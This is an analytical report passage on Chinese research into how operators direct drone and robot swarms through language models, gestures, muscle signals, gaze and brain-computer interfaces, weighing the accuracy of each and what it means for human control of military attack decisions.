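In the combat system of Shi and colleagues, a drone that finishes its last order moves on to a default action, and the default after "target search" is "missile launch". A pilot who asks a drone only to look for aircraft therefore also starts it towards attacking one. The drone still can't fire without authorisation, so the pilot keeps the final decision, but is asked to approve an attack that is already in progress and that they did not choose to begin.

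The software's designers set that default, and they also supply much of the "missing intent" in these systems. In the rescue experiment, the language model succeeded in 11% of missions on its own and in 62% once it had the stored tactics and worked examples. Whoever writes those tactics makes decisions for every later operator, most of whom will never read them. An expert with time to think may choose better than a tired operator in a hurry, but the operator then shares responsibility for a bad choice with someone who wasn't there.

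In tests of GenSwarm, the commands that saved the user the most thought were also the least reliable. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in the preprint of *GenSwarm* that prompts explaining how to do the task succeeded 74% to 78% of the time. Prompts that gave only the goal, or described the task as a person naturally might, succeeded 56% or 57% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect the model's limited skill at designing swarm behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

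Better models will help with part of this, because they misread fewer instructions and write fewer faulty programs. The Chinese experiments used models that are now old, such as Qwen-14B-Chat, GPT-4o and o1-mini. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), published in October, turned a single instruction into a reconnaissance mission and found the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated runs. But even a better model can't determine whether an operator wants the drones to follow ambulances on a given day if the instruction doesn't include that information.

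### Does a preview or a question solve the problem?

In the rescue experiment, having a person review the plan before it ran cut mission failures from 38% to 6%. Without review, drones flew into wind zones in 19% of missions, lost the radio link because of a badly placed relay in 12%, and failed among obstacles in 7%. Review added 76 seconds to the average mission. Its effect on workload is less certain. The results table gives a lower workload score with review than without, but the text swaps the two scores and describes review as a small extra burden.

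All three kinds of failure concern flying. The targets were simulated survivors who showed up as heat sources, and the operators didn't have to tell a survivor from anything else. Ji, Hu and colleagues report that the system replanned successfully in 97% of the cases that operators flagged, but not how many faulty plans the operators missed. Operators could miss a faulty plan by skimming the summary and pressing "confirm" without properly checking it.

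In the valley, a good preview would settle several of the ten questions. The operator could see the boundary on a map, the number of drones and the time limit. If the summary read "all moving motor vehicles, including civilian ones", the operator could correct it. If it read only "track vehicles", the order would still be ambiguous, and the operator would probably approve the summary because it matched the order.

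Even a perfect preview comes too early to show which vehicles the drones will find, so the operator would still need to make a later decision to influence a particular attack, as in the missile system of Shi and colleagues.

Automatic checks have a similar limit. *CommandSwarm* (2026) combines a safety filter with a list of permitted actions, so the system can reject malformed, unsupported or unsafe commands before any robot moves. This would stop a swarm from taking unauthorised actions, but if "track" is on the list, a command to track an ambulance passes the check as easily as a command to track a tank.

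Clarifying questions address the problem more directly because they let the operator supply the missing intent. The three Chinese systems in the first table mostly rely on the person to notice that something is wrong. The rescuer can reject a plan and the GenSwarm user can comment on a result, while the combat system instructs its language model to return only numbers. Whether a language-based system can actively gather the information it lacks is an open problem, according to *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026), which describes a test platform for drone-planning software.

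Answering all ten questions about the valley would be like filling in a form, so stating the goal in a sentence would have saved the operator very little work. The software therefore has to choose which questions to ask, and it can ask only about gaps it has detected. Lv and colleagues also point out that a crewed aircraft needs to stay silent while slipping past air defences, and its pilot couldn't answer a question without transmitting. It would make sense to ask only about choices that could get somebody hurt, such as what counts as a target, and to show the remaining assumptions in the preview. The drones would also need a safe default for when no answer comes, such as continuing to watch without attacking.

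## What can an operator tell a swarm by gesture, muscle signal or gaze?

An operator on foot may have no console and may be somewhere too noisy for voice commands. Several Chinese groups have therefore tried to let operators direct drones by moving a hand, tensing a muscle or looking at something. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Wearable gesture control design for unmanned aerial vehicle based on multi-sensor fusion*, argue that remote controls and ground stations are too bulky and complicated for quick control in difficult surroundings. The gloves and wristbands meant to replace them recognise a few dozen gestures at most, and sometimes only five. With five gestures, an operator can move or halt a group of robots but can't specify a particular target, such as one of several trucks.

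### From a hand movement to a command

Suppose someone wearing a wristband makes the gesture for "left". The contracting muscles produce tiny voltages, and electrodes in the band pick them up through the skin. Recording this activity is called electromyography (EMG). You, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Wearable Gesture Recognition for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe how software gets from such a signal to a gesture. Most of them work at North University of China in Taiyuan, and one belongs to Unit 32382 of the Chinese military. An EMG wristband that Wang, Niu and colleagues (2024) built for *BeyondVision* at Beihang University is a good example of the whole chain:

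1. The sensor records the movement. The Beihang band has 16 channels and samples each of them 2,000 times a second.
2. The software cleans the signal. A filter removes everything below 10 hertz as noise. Many systems also put all readings on a common scale, so that a strong one doesn't drown out a weak one.
3. The software classifies the signal. It cuts the recording into short stretches, and a neural network gives each stretch a gesture and a probability. The result is the gesture with the best score over several neighbouring stretches, so one odd reading can't settle it.
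4. The software looks up the command that belongs to the gesture.

The last step is purely a convention, so a pinch could mean "turn left" or "open fire", depending on which command a programmer has assigned to it.

A classifier also needs a "none" category, because people often move their hands without making a gesture. The Beihang band distinguishes 13 gestures and "none". It averaged 95.66% accuracy on data from 20 participants, but it detected a gesture in about 7% of the samples in which the wearer had made none. The researchers tested it on a video game, where false detections are harmless.

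### What each sensor needs and how it fails

- **Cameras** need light and a clear view, but the operator doesn't have to wear anything. They miss fingers hidden behind other fingers and pinches of less than a centimetre. If the camera is on the drone, height adds another problem, because *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) notes that the steep viewing angle distorts the body's outline. You and colleagues consider cameras unsuitable where control has to be both fast and safe.
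- **Motion sensors**, usually accelerometers and gyroscopes in a glove, are cheap and resist outside interference. But they have trouble with small movements. People also make the same gesture at different speeds, and even one person varies from one occasion to the next.
- **EMG wristbands** respond quickly and detect slight movements, even when nobody can see the hand. They need close contact with the skin, and sweat or tired muscles disturb the signal. Muscles differ so much between people that most bands have to learn each wearer's signals.
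- **Eye trackers** need a screen or headset, a calibration, and a head that stays within range. Their worst failure has nothing to do with the optics: people constantly look at things they don't want to act on.

An EMG wristband, which recognizes gestures from muscle signals, takes considerable effort to calibrate. *基于迁移学习的肌电信号手势识别方法研究* shortened calibration by starting from a network already trained on other gestures. The network reached 80.2% accuracy after 20 repetitions of each gesture, so it still got about one in five wrong. An operator who is hurt or exhausted couldn't simply hand the wristband to a colleague, because it would need recalibrating.

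Some teams combine sensors to make up for the weaknesses of each. You and colleagues cite a system with both motion and muscle-signal (EMG) sensors that recognised gestures 85.4% of the time, 0.6 seconds after the movement began.

### Good results with one drone

The highest accuracy figures come from gloves that control a single aircraft. Liu and colleagues, at Hebei University of Technology and an institute of the defence electronics group CETC, built a glove with fibre-optic and motion sensors. In simulation, it recognised 32 static gestures with 99.7% accuracy and 13 dynamic ones with 99.9%. They then used it to fly a drone in a real setting and found that it responded quickly.

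In *A Two-Stage Real-Time Gesture Recognition Framework for UAV Control*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a glove on people whose movements the software had not been trained on, which is harder than recognizing familiar users. The system recognized 15 gestures with 98.27% accuracy. This suggests that gloves may not need the personal calibration that EMG bands usually do. The work came from two Chinese research bodies, one of them devoted to military medicine.

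Recognising a gesture is only part of controlling a drone. *Online Hand Gesture Detection and Recognition for UAV Motion Planning* (2023), from East China University of Science and Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences, describes the steps from hand movement to aircraft control. The system used a glove with a motion sensor on each fingertip and one on the back of the hand. One classifier detected whether the wearer was gesturing, and a second identified which of ten gestures it was.

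Accuracy in live use was 92%. Classification took only 7.5 milliseconds, but the drone responded about three seconds after the gesture, because the software recorded two seconds of movement before classifying it and the drone took about another second to react. A faster processor would therefore barely shorten the delay. At cruising speed, NUDT's fixed-wing drones of 2019 would cover 57 metres in three seconds. You and colleagues warn that even a slight delay can cause an accident.

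Five people who had never flown a drone guided one around a square course in a space 5.4 metres wide. They needed 12 gestures and took 146 seconds on average. The drone planned its own path around obstacles, so a gesture only had to give it a direction. That makes mistakes less serious, but they are still likely. At 92% accuracy per gesture, the chance of getting 12 right in a row is only about 37%, if the errors are independent.

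These tests also took place in calm conditions. In *Enhancing Gesture-Based Human-Drone Interaction in Emergency Scenarios*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the gestures people make in emergencies. Twelve participants at Beihang wore a virtual-reality headset showing the view from a drone and responded to simulated obstacles of varying urgency with any gesture they liked. The researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person secretly does the work of the recognition software.

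The researchers collected 211 gestures. In serious emergencies, people moved their hands faster and more smoothly than when there was none. A classifier trained only on relaxed volunteers may therefore perform worse in an emergency. The study involved a single drone and a person trying to keep it safe, so people might react differently to a swarm that is about to hit the wrong thing.

### NUDT's table-top swarm

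The command "left" is unambiguous for one aircraft, but for a group it raises questions such as whether every robot should go left and what happens to the spacing between them. *DVRP-MHSI* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an indoor platform that a team at NUDT built to study these questions.

The floor is made of four large touch screens laid together, and the swarm of small robots drives on top. Each robot has three wheels that let it move in any direction and a 3D-printed chassis, which keeps it cheap. The screens identify a robot by its shape or by a code on its underside, and locate it to within millimetres. They can also display a scene beneath the robots, such as a fire to put out, and respond to a person's touch.

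One computer runs the robots and another handles the input devices. The team connected a brain-signal headset (covered in the next section), a muscle-signal (EMG) wristband and an eye tracker. Researchers can swap these devices without rewriting the robots' software, because each device only has to send messages in an agreed format. Several devices, or several people, can connect at once.

For the EMG test, the team used its own eight-channel wristband and five gestures, which stood for stop, up, down, left and right ("up" and "down" are directions across the floor). The researchers chose gestures that differed as much as possible from one another. The participant first trained the classifier, a small neural network, on their own muscle signals.

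A hand changing from one gesture to another may briefly resemble a third gesture. The software therefore waits until the result is stable before it sends a new command, which adds about half a second. For robots on a table, preventing false commands is worth a slower "stop". One participant moved ten robots at the same time using this method.

In the first of the eye-tracking test's two parts, a robot kept driving to wherever the participant looked on the screen. The participant looked at the four corners in turn, and the robot followed. This control is very direct, but the person can't look around without sending the robot somewhere. Designers of gaze interfaces call this the "Midas touch" problem.

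In the second part, the participant drew a path with their eyes while the tracker was recording, and the software fitted a smooth curve to the wobbly line. Three robots followed the curve in formation only after they received a separate command to move, so a stray glance would have spoiled the drawing but not moved the robots.

Zhu and colleagues present these experiments as straightforward demonstrations with ground robots and regard the platform itself as their main contribution. They report no error rates for either device. The wristband would be easier to take outdoors than the rest, since its commands don't depend on the touch screens. The gaze control would need a display that accurately showed the positions of the drones and everything around them, which is much harder to provide over a battlefield than on a table that tracks every robot.

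### Using the hand and the eyes together

In *Shared Control of Multi-Robot Formations* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2022), the operator uses a hand controller with force feedback to move a formation of mobile robots, and gaze to change its shape. The robots keep the formation and avoid obstacles and one another by themselves. This is shared control, in which a stated rule combines the person's input with the machines' own decisions. Combining hand and gaze control reduced the operator's load and raised control efficiency by 17.42% compared with the hand controller alone.

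The rule can also change during a mission. You et al. suggest continually adjusting the weight given to the operator's commands, based on factors such as distance and how tired the hand is. This could prevent crashes, but an operator's "stop" would also carry less weight after a long shift unless the designers exempted it.

Other Chinese researchers have tried to free the operator from constant steering. In *Human-Swarm Robots Interaction Approach Based on Virtual Reality and Eye Tracking*, a person wearing a headset used eye movements to make a real robot swarm roam, pursue a target and follow a path. *HI-GVF*, a follow-up by several members of the NUDT team (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses a "guiding vector field", in effect a map of arrows that gives each robot a direction based on its position. The person influences the arrows and doesn't have to drive any of the robots.

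The following table separates the systems that controlled one machine from those that controlled a group.

| System | Input | What it controlled | What the person could order | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Hebei | Glove | One drone | Flight commands from 45 gestures | 99.7% and 99.9% accuracy in simulation |
| *Online Hand Gesture Detection and Recognition for UAV Motion Planning* | Glove | One drone | Flight directions from ten gestures | 92% accuracy, about 3 seconds' delay, five novice pilots |
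| Zhu and colleagues, muscle test | EMG wristband | Ten ground robots | Stop and four directions | One participant, about 0.5 seconds' added delay |
| Zhu and colleagues, gaze test | Eye tracker | One ground robot, then three | A destination, then a path | Successful demonstration |
| Qin and colleagues | Hand controller and eye tracker | A formation of ground robots | Movement and change of shape | 17.42% more efficient than the hand controller alone |

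The group systems all let the operator control where the robots go or what shape they form. *Fluidic Body*, in which researchers elsewhere propose treating a swarm like a liquid that the hand can stir, likewise notes that operators mostly specify geometry in existing methods (*Fluidic Body*, 2026).

### What five gestures can express

With five gestures, an operator can choose from only five messages at any moment. In the NUDT test, "left" meant that all ten robots should go left. There was no gesture for "only the third robot", "the blue car" or "unless there are people nearby".

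One common way to get more commands from a small set of gestures is to use modes, so that the same gesture means something different in each mode. *HGIC* (2024), a camera-based system for directing several drones, has five modes: navigation, formation, task, configuration and safety. Five gestures in each of five modes would give 25 commands. The operator then has to remember which mode is active, because a gesture that widens the formation in one might start a pursuit in another. You and colleagues consider static gestures well suited to switching modes, since a pilot doesn't need to switch continuously.

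The other way is to combine gestures into sequences. Wearers of the glove from East China University of Science and Technology make an opening gesture and then give a direction, partly to reduce accidental commands. A set of five gestures gives 25 possible sequences of two and 125 of three.

In principle, an operator could pick one of thirty vehicles with NUDT's wristband by using the four direction gestures as a code and leaving "stop" with its usual meaning. A sequence of two gestures gives only 16 combinations, so the operator would need three, which give 64. The waiting time alone would be a second and a half. If the software recognised each gesture 92% of the time, about one attempt in five would contain a mistake.

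But a more basic problem than speed is that the code doesn't work without a display. "Left, left, up" identifies a vehicle only if the operator and the software use the same numbered list of vehicles, and the operator has to see which number belongs to which vehicle.

With a display, five gestures would be enough to select individual vehicles. The four directional gestures could move a highlight from one vehicle to the next, as on a television remote, and the fifth could select the highlighted one. The wristband would then have no gesture left for "stop", so the designers would need a sixth gesture or a separate button.

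### Adding "that one"

People usually solve this problem by pointing. A soldier who points at a truck and says "that one" doesn't need a numbered list, provided the listener can see the same truck. But pointing is imprecise at a distance. If the soldier's arm is off by two degrees, the line of the arm misses a truck one kilometre away by 35 metres.

Gaze at a screen has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a display 60 centimetres wide shows six kilometres of road and the operator sits 60 centimetres away, a one-degree error shifts the gaze point by about a centimetre, or 100 metres on the ground. The operator could not select one of two trucks in a convoy by gaze without zooming in, which makes the rest of the swarm harder to follow.

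In *Multimodal Fusion of Voice and Gesture Data for UAV Control*, Xiang, Tan and colleagues (2022) built commands from three parts: an object, an action and a degree. For example, the operator might choose a drone and move it forward a large distance. A hand posture can indicate that the command concerns drones, while a spoken command can also include a drone's number.

Gestures alone were correct 77% of the time and speech alone 84%, but the combination reached 96%. Ten volunteers then explored a virtual city with the system, and only 18 of their 811 movement commands went wrong. In this system, a number identifies one of the operator's own drones, but a vehicle a camera has just found has no number until the software assigns one.

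A Chinese patent application, *Unmanned aerial vehicle control method based on natural language and eye movement*, comes closer to pointing. It proposes combining a person's gaze with their speech, which a large language model would interpret. An operator might look at a truck on the screen and say "follow that", using gaze to pick the object and speech to give the action. Since nothing happens until the person speaks, this would also avoid most of the Midas touch problem.

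NUDT's platform could probably support a similar combination, in which the operator chooses a target by looking at it and confirms the choice with a gesture detected from muscle signals. But Zhu and colleagues tested the devices separately. Gao, Fu and Li (2024) found in *Design and Implementation of Gesture Interaction for a Command and Control System* that gesture research for command and control systems was still generally lacking.

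An operator needs far fewer signals to accept or refuse an attack than to describe one. If the display shows a single target and the planned strike, the operator needs only "yes" and "no", and any of these devices can convey that. Accuracy then becomes the difficulty, because software that is 92% accurate would misread two or three gestures in thirty decisions, and some of those errors could turn a refusal into an approval.

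Designers could require the operator to approve each attack twice. In the worst case, where every misread "no" is taken as a "yes", this would cut the chance of a false approval from 8% to 0.64%, provided the errors were independent. It would also block about 15% of genuine approvals on the first attempt, compared with 8% for a single gesture. A system could also treat any unclear signal as a refusal, or use an ordinary button for the decision so that it doesn't have to interpret a muscle signal.

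## How does a brain-computer interface turn attention into a drone command?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a machine, so an operator could direct drones without speaking or using their hands. Chinese drone researchers mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Implanted electrodes pick up a clearer signal but require surgery. *A survey on encoding and decoding technology of non-invasive brain-computer interface* (2023) says systems without implants have attracted wide interest because they are safe and portable.

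In many brain-computer interfaces for drones, the operator looks at one of several flickering options on a screen, and software works out from the EEG which option the operator is looking at. The operator can choose only from the options shown.

### Imagining a command

With some BCIs, the operator imagines a movement instead of looking at a flickering screen. When a person imagines moving the right hand, certain brain rhythms weaken over the area that controls hand movement, mainly on the left side of the brain. When they imagine moving the left hand, the rhythms weaken mainly on the right.

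Dai and Zhang (2025), in *Research on Security of Low-altitude Brain-Computer Interface and Human-Machine Integration Technology*, describe how software distinguishes left-hand signals from right-hand ones. The software keeps signals between 5 and 30 hertz and combines the electrode signals in the way that best separates left from right. It then compares the energy in two frequency bands, 8–12 and 15–30 hertz, and a classifier picks the more likely hand.

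Early research on swarms took place outside China and included attempts to read richer commands. *Towards Brain-Computer Interfaces for Drone Swarm Control* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2020) mentions two American studies by Karavas and colleagues. The 2015 study found signs of a swarm's group behavior in the EEG of a person watching it. The 2017 study combined EEG with a joystick to control a robot swarm.

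In a 2020 study, Jeong and colleagues at Korea University asked seven people to imagine a swarm of 50 simulated drones hovering, splitting in two, dispersing or gathering. Each person did this 200 times, for four seconds each time. Software identified the right command from scalp recordings of their brain activity in 36.7% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Accuracy ranged from 28.4% to 41.3% between participants. The researchers only analysed recordings, so the participants did not steer the drones. Software has improved since then, but the experiment shows how hard it is to distinguish even four imagined commands using signals from the scalp.

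### Why flicker works better

When a person looks at a square that brightens and dims 12 times a second, the visual part of the brain produces a rhythm of 12 cycles a second, with weaker rhythms at multiples of that frequency, such as 24 and 36. This response is called a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). If every option on a screen flickers at its own frequency, the rhythm in the EEG shows which one the person is looking at. Attention strengthens the rhythm, but where the person looks matters most.

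The operator doesn't have to learn a mental skill, because the brain responds to flicker without practice. *UAV Target Detection and Tracking Integrating a Dynamic Brain–Computer Interface* (2026), by researchers at Wuhan University of Technology and partners including a school of the Army Engineering University, reports that the brain's rhythmic response usually settles within 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The response is strongest for flicker between 8 and 17 hertz.

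Zhu and colleagues at NUDT chose flicker for their table-top robots for similar reasons. They considered imagination alone too inaccurate, whereas SSVEP conveys information quickly and needs few training sessions.

### From flicker to a decision

The decoding method in the NUDT test is canonical correlation analysis. It compares the EEG with an artificial pattern for each flicker frequency and picks the closest match:

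1. The screen shows the options, each flickering at a different frequency.
2. The cap records the EEG while the person looks at one of them. The recording forms a table, X, with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment. Eleven electrodes sampled 1,000 times a second would give 11 rows and 1,000 columns for each second.
3. For each frequency f, the software calculates a set of reference waves, Y. The set contains a sine and a cosine wave at f, and usually further pairs at 2f, 3f and so on, to match the weaker rhythms in the brain's response.
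4. The software calculates how well the EEG can be made to match each set of references.
5. It selects the option with the highest score.

The score in the fourth step is

**ρ(f) = max over a and b of corr(aᵀX, bᵀY)**

Here a is a list of weights, one for each electrode, and aᵀX is the weighted sum of the electrode signals, which forms a single trace. Likewise, bᵀY is a weighted sum of the reference waves. "Corr" is the correlation between these two traces. For traces u and v that each average zero, it equals Σuv / √(Σu² × Σv²), where the sums run over all the moments in the recording. The method finds the weights that maximize the correlation, and that maximum, between 0 and 1, is the score for that frequency.

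The references include both a sine and a cosine because the brain's rhythm lags behind the flicker by an amount that differs from person to person, and a weighted sum of the two can match any lag. The electrode weights help reduce interference. If two electrodes pick up the same interference but different amounts of the visual rhythm, subtracting one signal from the other removes much of the interference and leaves some of the rhythm.

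Suppose a screen has three options, at 10, 12 and 15 hertz, and they score 0.28, 0.61 and 0.25. The software selects the 12-hertz option and is probably right. If the scores were 0.28, 0.31 and 0.30, it would still select 12 hertz, even though the person might not have been looking at any of the options. The basic method always selects an option, so designers who want to allow "no choice" have to add a minimum score or another safeguard.

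### Forty areas and a group of robots

In the NUDT test, an overhead camera filmed the robots' touch-screen floor, and software divided the image into 40 equal areas. When the participant began a selection, the areas flickered at frequencies between 8 and 16 hertz, in steps of 0.2 hertz. If the frequencies ran in order from 8 hertz, area 26 would have flickered at 13 hertz.

The participant wore a wireless cap with 64 electrodes and looked at area 26. The software calculated how likely each area was to be the intended one and picked the most likely. The robots started scattered across the floor. One drove to the chosen area, and the others then moved into place around it.

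One selection therefore moved several robots without the participant steering any of them. This made it an O(1) command, like drawing a search area on a map, but the participant chose only the place. The programmers had decided in advance that the robots would gather there, and the robots' software handled the movement.

As with the wristband and the eye tracker, Zhu and colleagues reported no error rate, nor did they say how long a selection took. The test therefore shows that the method can work, but not how reliably or how quickly. Selections could be slow because the flicker frequencies are so close together. Flickers at 13.0 and 13.2 hertz take five seconds to drift apart by a full cycle. Software can tell them apart sooner, but shorter recordings make neighbouring frequencies easier to confuse.

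A grid also limits how precisely the operator can point. If a drone's image covered 400 by 250 metres of ground, 40 equal areas could each measure 50 by 50 metres. The operator could then send a group of robots to a crossroads but couldn't pick out one car there, because everything inside an area shares the same flicker.

### A flickering box for each vehicle

The Wuhan researchers removed this limit by attaching the flicker to objects. Their software detects vehicles in a drone's video, gives each one an identity number and draws a flickering box that moves with it. When the operator looks at a box for about a second, the software decodes the frequency, looks up the vehicle and turns the drone's camera to follow it. The software then tracks the vehicle, so the operator can look away.

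The display offered up to nine vehicles, with frequencies from 8 to 17 hertz. Across all 15 participants, five of whom had no training, the software identified the intended vehicle 85.31% of the time from one second of EEG. The three best performers then tested the complete system, making 54 selections each. On average, 91.98% were correct, so about 13 of the 162 selections went to the wrong vehicle. The camera followed that vehicle anyway, because the researchers had the system carry out every decision so that participants could see their results.

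In this test, the drone sat on a mechanical rig that imitated the motion of flight, above a screen playing traffic video recorded from about 50 metres up. The researchers said they did not fly it because they could not guarantee safety with consumer-grade parts and complex radio conditions. The rig reproduced vibration, but the operators were indoors.

Of the Chinese brain-controlled systems described here, this one comes closest to offering the choice an operator would need to make about a particular target. It lets the operator select a specific vehicle, while the NUDT grid only lets them select a location. Every selection is a command to follow, so the operator still can't signal that a vehicle should be left alone.

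### Choosing from a menu

As with hand gestures, a programmer decides what each flicker means. The software decodes only which frequency the person was looking at, not why they looked there or what they hoped would happen. *A survey of brain-computer interface-based unmanned aerial vehicle control systems* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2023), a review from NUDT, describes BCI control more broadly, as natural interaction through the direct decoding of brain signals.

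Whoever designs the display decides which objects the operator can select. The Wuhan team trained its detector on 2,850 aerial images in which people had labelled only vehicles. A pedestrian beside a truck gets no box, and neither does a truck that the detector misses. An operator who notices either one can't select it by looking at it.

With a flickering keyboard, an operator could select letters to write any sentence, and a language model could turn it into a plan for the drones. This would give the operator much more freedom, but the operator would have to express the intention in words, and the BCI would only be a slow way to type them. At three seconds per character, "track vehicles" would take 42 seconds. With 90% accuracy per character and no corrections, the chance of typing all 14 characters correctly would be about 23%. The typed order would also be as ambiguous as the same words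 spoken aloud.

### How much information a selection carries

Researchers compare BCIs by their information transfer rate, which combines the number of options with the accuracy. The standard formula for the information in one selection, in bits, is

**B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]**

N is the number of options and P is the probability of a correct selection. The first term is the information in a perfect selection, which is one bit for two equally likely options, two bits for four, and so on. The other two terms are negative and account for the information lost to errors.

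For 40 options and an assumed accuracy of 90%, the three terms are 5.32, −0.14 and −0.86, which add up to about 4.32 bits per selection.

The same formula makes other experiments easier to compare. In a recent experiment from Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, *基于稀疏注意力机制的多域 SSVEP 信号识别方法*, Zhang and Li used a neural network to distinguish four flicker frequencies using one second of EEG. It was 93.54% accurate in tests across different people.

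| Test | Options | Accuracy | Bits per selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, imagined swarm commands | 4 | 36.7% | 0.05 |
| Zhang and Li, flicker | 4 | 93.54% | 1.55 |
| *UAV Target Detection and Tracking Integrating a Dynamic Brain–Computer Interface*, flickering boxes | 9 | 91.98% | 2.53 |
| Flickering grid with an assumed accuracy | 40 | 90% | 4.32 |

The first two rows have the same number of options, but a selection made by flicker carries about 30 times as much information as one made by imagination. Designers can also add options, and the Wuhan paper cites an SSVEP interface with 112.

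Researchers calculate the rate per minute by multiplying the bits per selection by the number of selections in a minute, so the result depends heavily on what they count as time. Zhang and Li report 93.13 bits per minute, which corresponds to one selection every second and leaves no time for the person to find and look at the next option. The Wuhan team reports 42.42 bits per minute, or roughly one selection every 3.6 seconds. A complete trial took eight seconds: two for a cue, four for the flicker and two for rest. Counting all eight would reduce the rate to about 19 bits per minute. The published rates are useful for comparing decoders, but they are a poor guide to how fast an operator could work through a list of real decisions.

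The formula also assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones. In the Wuhan experiments, errors clustered between neighbouring frequencies, especially 8 and 9 hertz. A designer can therefore give neighbouring frequencies to options that would be harmless to confuse.

A greater problem for attack decisions is that the formula counts every mistake as equally bad. A screen with four options and 99% accuracy carries 1.90 bits per selection, less than half as much as the 40-option grid at 90%, even though the grid gets ten times as many selections wrong. The grid may still suit an operator moving robots around a floor, who can correct a mistake with the next selection, but an operator refusing an attack would be much better off with the four options.

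### Flying one drone by brain signals

The clearest Chinese example with a military purpose is a system for controlling a single drone, described in *Remote Brain-controlled Unmanned Aerial Vehicle System Based on Brain-machine Interface* (2024). Liu, Zhang and colleagues built it at the Beijing Institute of Technology, with partners including a Beihang University institute in Hangzhou, so that soldiers could scout a battlefield from a distance.

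Eight participants used the system for a navigation task, with an average completion rate of 0.95 and an average time of 100.46 seconds. The team's closed-loop controller uses feedback to correct the result of each command. The system did significantly better than a brain-controlled drone with an open-loop controller, which doesn't use feedback. In a companion paper, *Remote-Oriented Brain-Controlled Unmanned Aerial Vehicle for IoT*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2024) explain that the system relies on the brain's responses to visual stimuli. They found that it significantly reduced the user's workload, and suggest civilian uses such as search and rescue, traffic monitoring and power-line inspection.

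The completion rate of 0.95 describes the whole navigation task, so it can't be compared with the 91.98% of correct selections in Wuhan. A pilot who sends a drone slightly to the left by mistake can steer it back and still finish, so the completion rate can be high even when quite a few commands are wrong. The result shows that a person can get one drone to its destination by brain signals, which is useful for reconnaissance, but the task did not involve choosing among targets or directing a group.

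The 2026 World Robot Contest also included brain-controlled flight, with teams flying small commercial Tello drones using commands such as take off, land, forward, left and rotate. In one round, two teams raced through a series of positions. In the other, they had up to 12 minutes to capture positions by landing in circles 30 centimetres across or by popping balloons with a needle mounted on the drone. A teammate could help on the field and talk to the person wearing the cap.

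One referee watched for cheating, which included controlling the drone by hand, by eye movements or by muscle signals. A pilot using flicker could still select a command by looking at it, as long as the signal came from the brain and not from a device that tracks the eyes. The contest was open to any team of up to six people, so its rules don't show the limit of what a military laboratory can do. But they suggest that landing one small drone in a circle by brain signals was still a worthwhile challenge in 2026.

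In *Review of Non-invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Continuous Motor Control* (2026), Xu, Jia and colleagues at Tianjin University distinguish between picking separate commands and controlling speed or direction smoothly. Software can imitate smooth control by adding up a stream of separate selections, or it can estimate the movement directly from the EEG. They conclude that smooth control without implants is possible, but that many studies are limited to specific tasks and controlled surroundings. They also found no standard way to evaluate such systems, so it is hard to say which is best.

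Some Chinese work does concern groups of drones. Dai and Zhang cite a 2023 design for controlling a drone formation through a BCI, which Zhang co-wrote. NUDT researchers have also used brain signals to influence a plan that a group of robots had already made, which goes beyond choosing a place.

### Calibration and changing brains

Canonical correlation needs no earlier recordings of the user, which would let soldiers share a headset, but it is less accurate on short EEG samples. With one second of EEG from one participant in Wuhan, it was right only 42.59% of the time, compared with 79.63% for a method trained on that person's earlier recordings.

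The team designed an improved method to learn from as few as five recordings per option. For nine options, that is 45 recordings, or six minutes if each takes eight seconds. This is acceptable before a planned mission, but as with an EMG wristband, it makes handing over control to a colleague mid-mission hard.

Some people also have a weak brain response to flicker, which researchers call "BCI illiteracy". For one such participant, the improved method raised average accuracy from 74.07% with basic canonical correlation to 88.89%. Better decoding can make the technology usable for more people, though an army would still want to test each operator.

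Even a good calibration can become less accurate over time. Xiao, Xin and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Adaptive Brain-Computer Interface Research* that EEG signals and the user's state of mind fluctuate, which makes control less stable. They recommend adaptive systems that keep adjusting the display and the decoder to the user. Such a system might still work late in a long shift, when the operator's brain responses have changed, but it would need a reliable way to detect which of its earlier selections had been wrong.

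### Tired eyes and moving heads

Staring at flickering boxes is tiring. The Wuhan researchers tried red, green, blue and white flicker and found that colour made little difference to accuracy. They reduced the strain by requiring the operator's attention only during selection and leaving the tracking to software.

*Control System of Robotic Arm Based on Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials* describes another remedy. The system offers 12 options and lets the user look away sooner when the brain response is clear, but allows more time when it is unclear. Users took an average of 2.18 seconds per command. A tired operator would therefore slow down before making more mistakes, which is safer if there is time to spare.

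Movement is harder to deal with because blinks and tense muscles produce electrical signals that mix with the EEG. Participants in Wuhan sat about 60 centimetres from a monitor and tried to blink as little as possible during the flicker. Someone riding in a vehicle or walking with a tablet couldn't do that for long. Sunlight can also wash out the screen and weaken the brain's response, so the researchers suggest trying augmented-reality glasses outdoors.

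*A Wearable SSVEP-Based BCI System for Quadcopter Control* describes software that detected when the user's head was moving and made the drone hover until the signal was usable again. Hovering is a sensible default for a quadcopter, but fixed-wing drones like those in NUDT's 2019 swarm can't do it. Their designers would have to choose something else, such as circling. An armed drone would also need a rule for what happens to an attack already under way.

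### Looking without choosing

The Wuhan researchers argue that their BCI avoids the "Midas touch" problem of eye trackers because a quick glance is too short to produce a steady rhythm in the brain. This is a good argument for brief glances, but an operator has to look at a truck for several seconds to tell whether it is carrying soldiers or refugees. A system that needs about one second of EEG might interpret that look as a decision to select the truck.

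Designers can let operators look at the display without issuing a command. The quadcopter system has a switch that lets the user turn brain control on and off, and the robotic arm has a dummy option that lets the user decide when to issue a command. For a decision about an attack, it would probably be safest to leave the flicker off while the operator studies the image and start it only when the operator is ready to answer. The operator would need another way to start the flicker, most obviously a button, but could then also use a button to give the answer.

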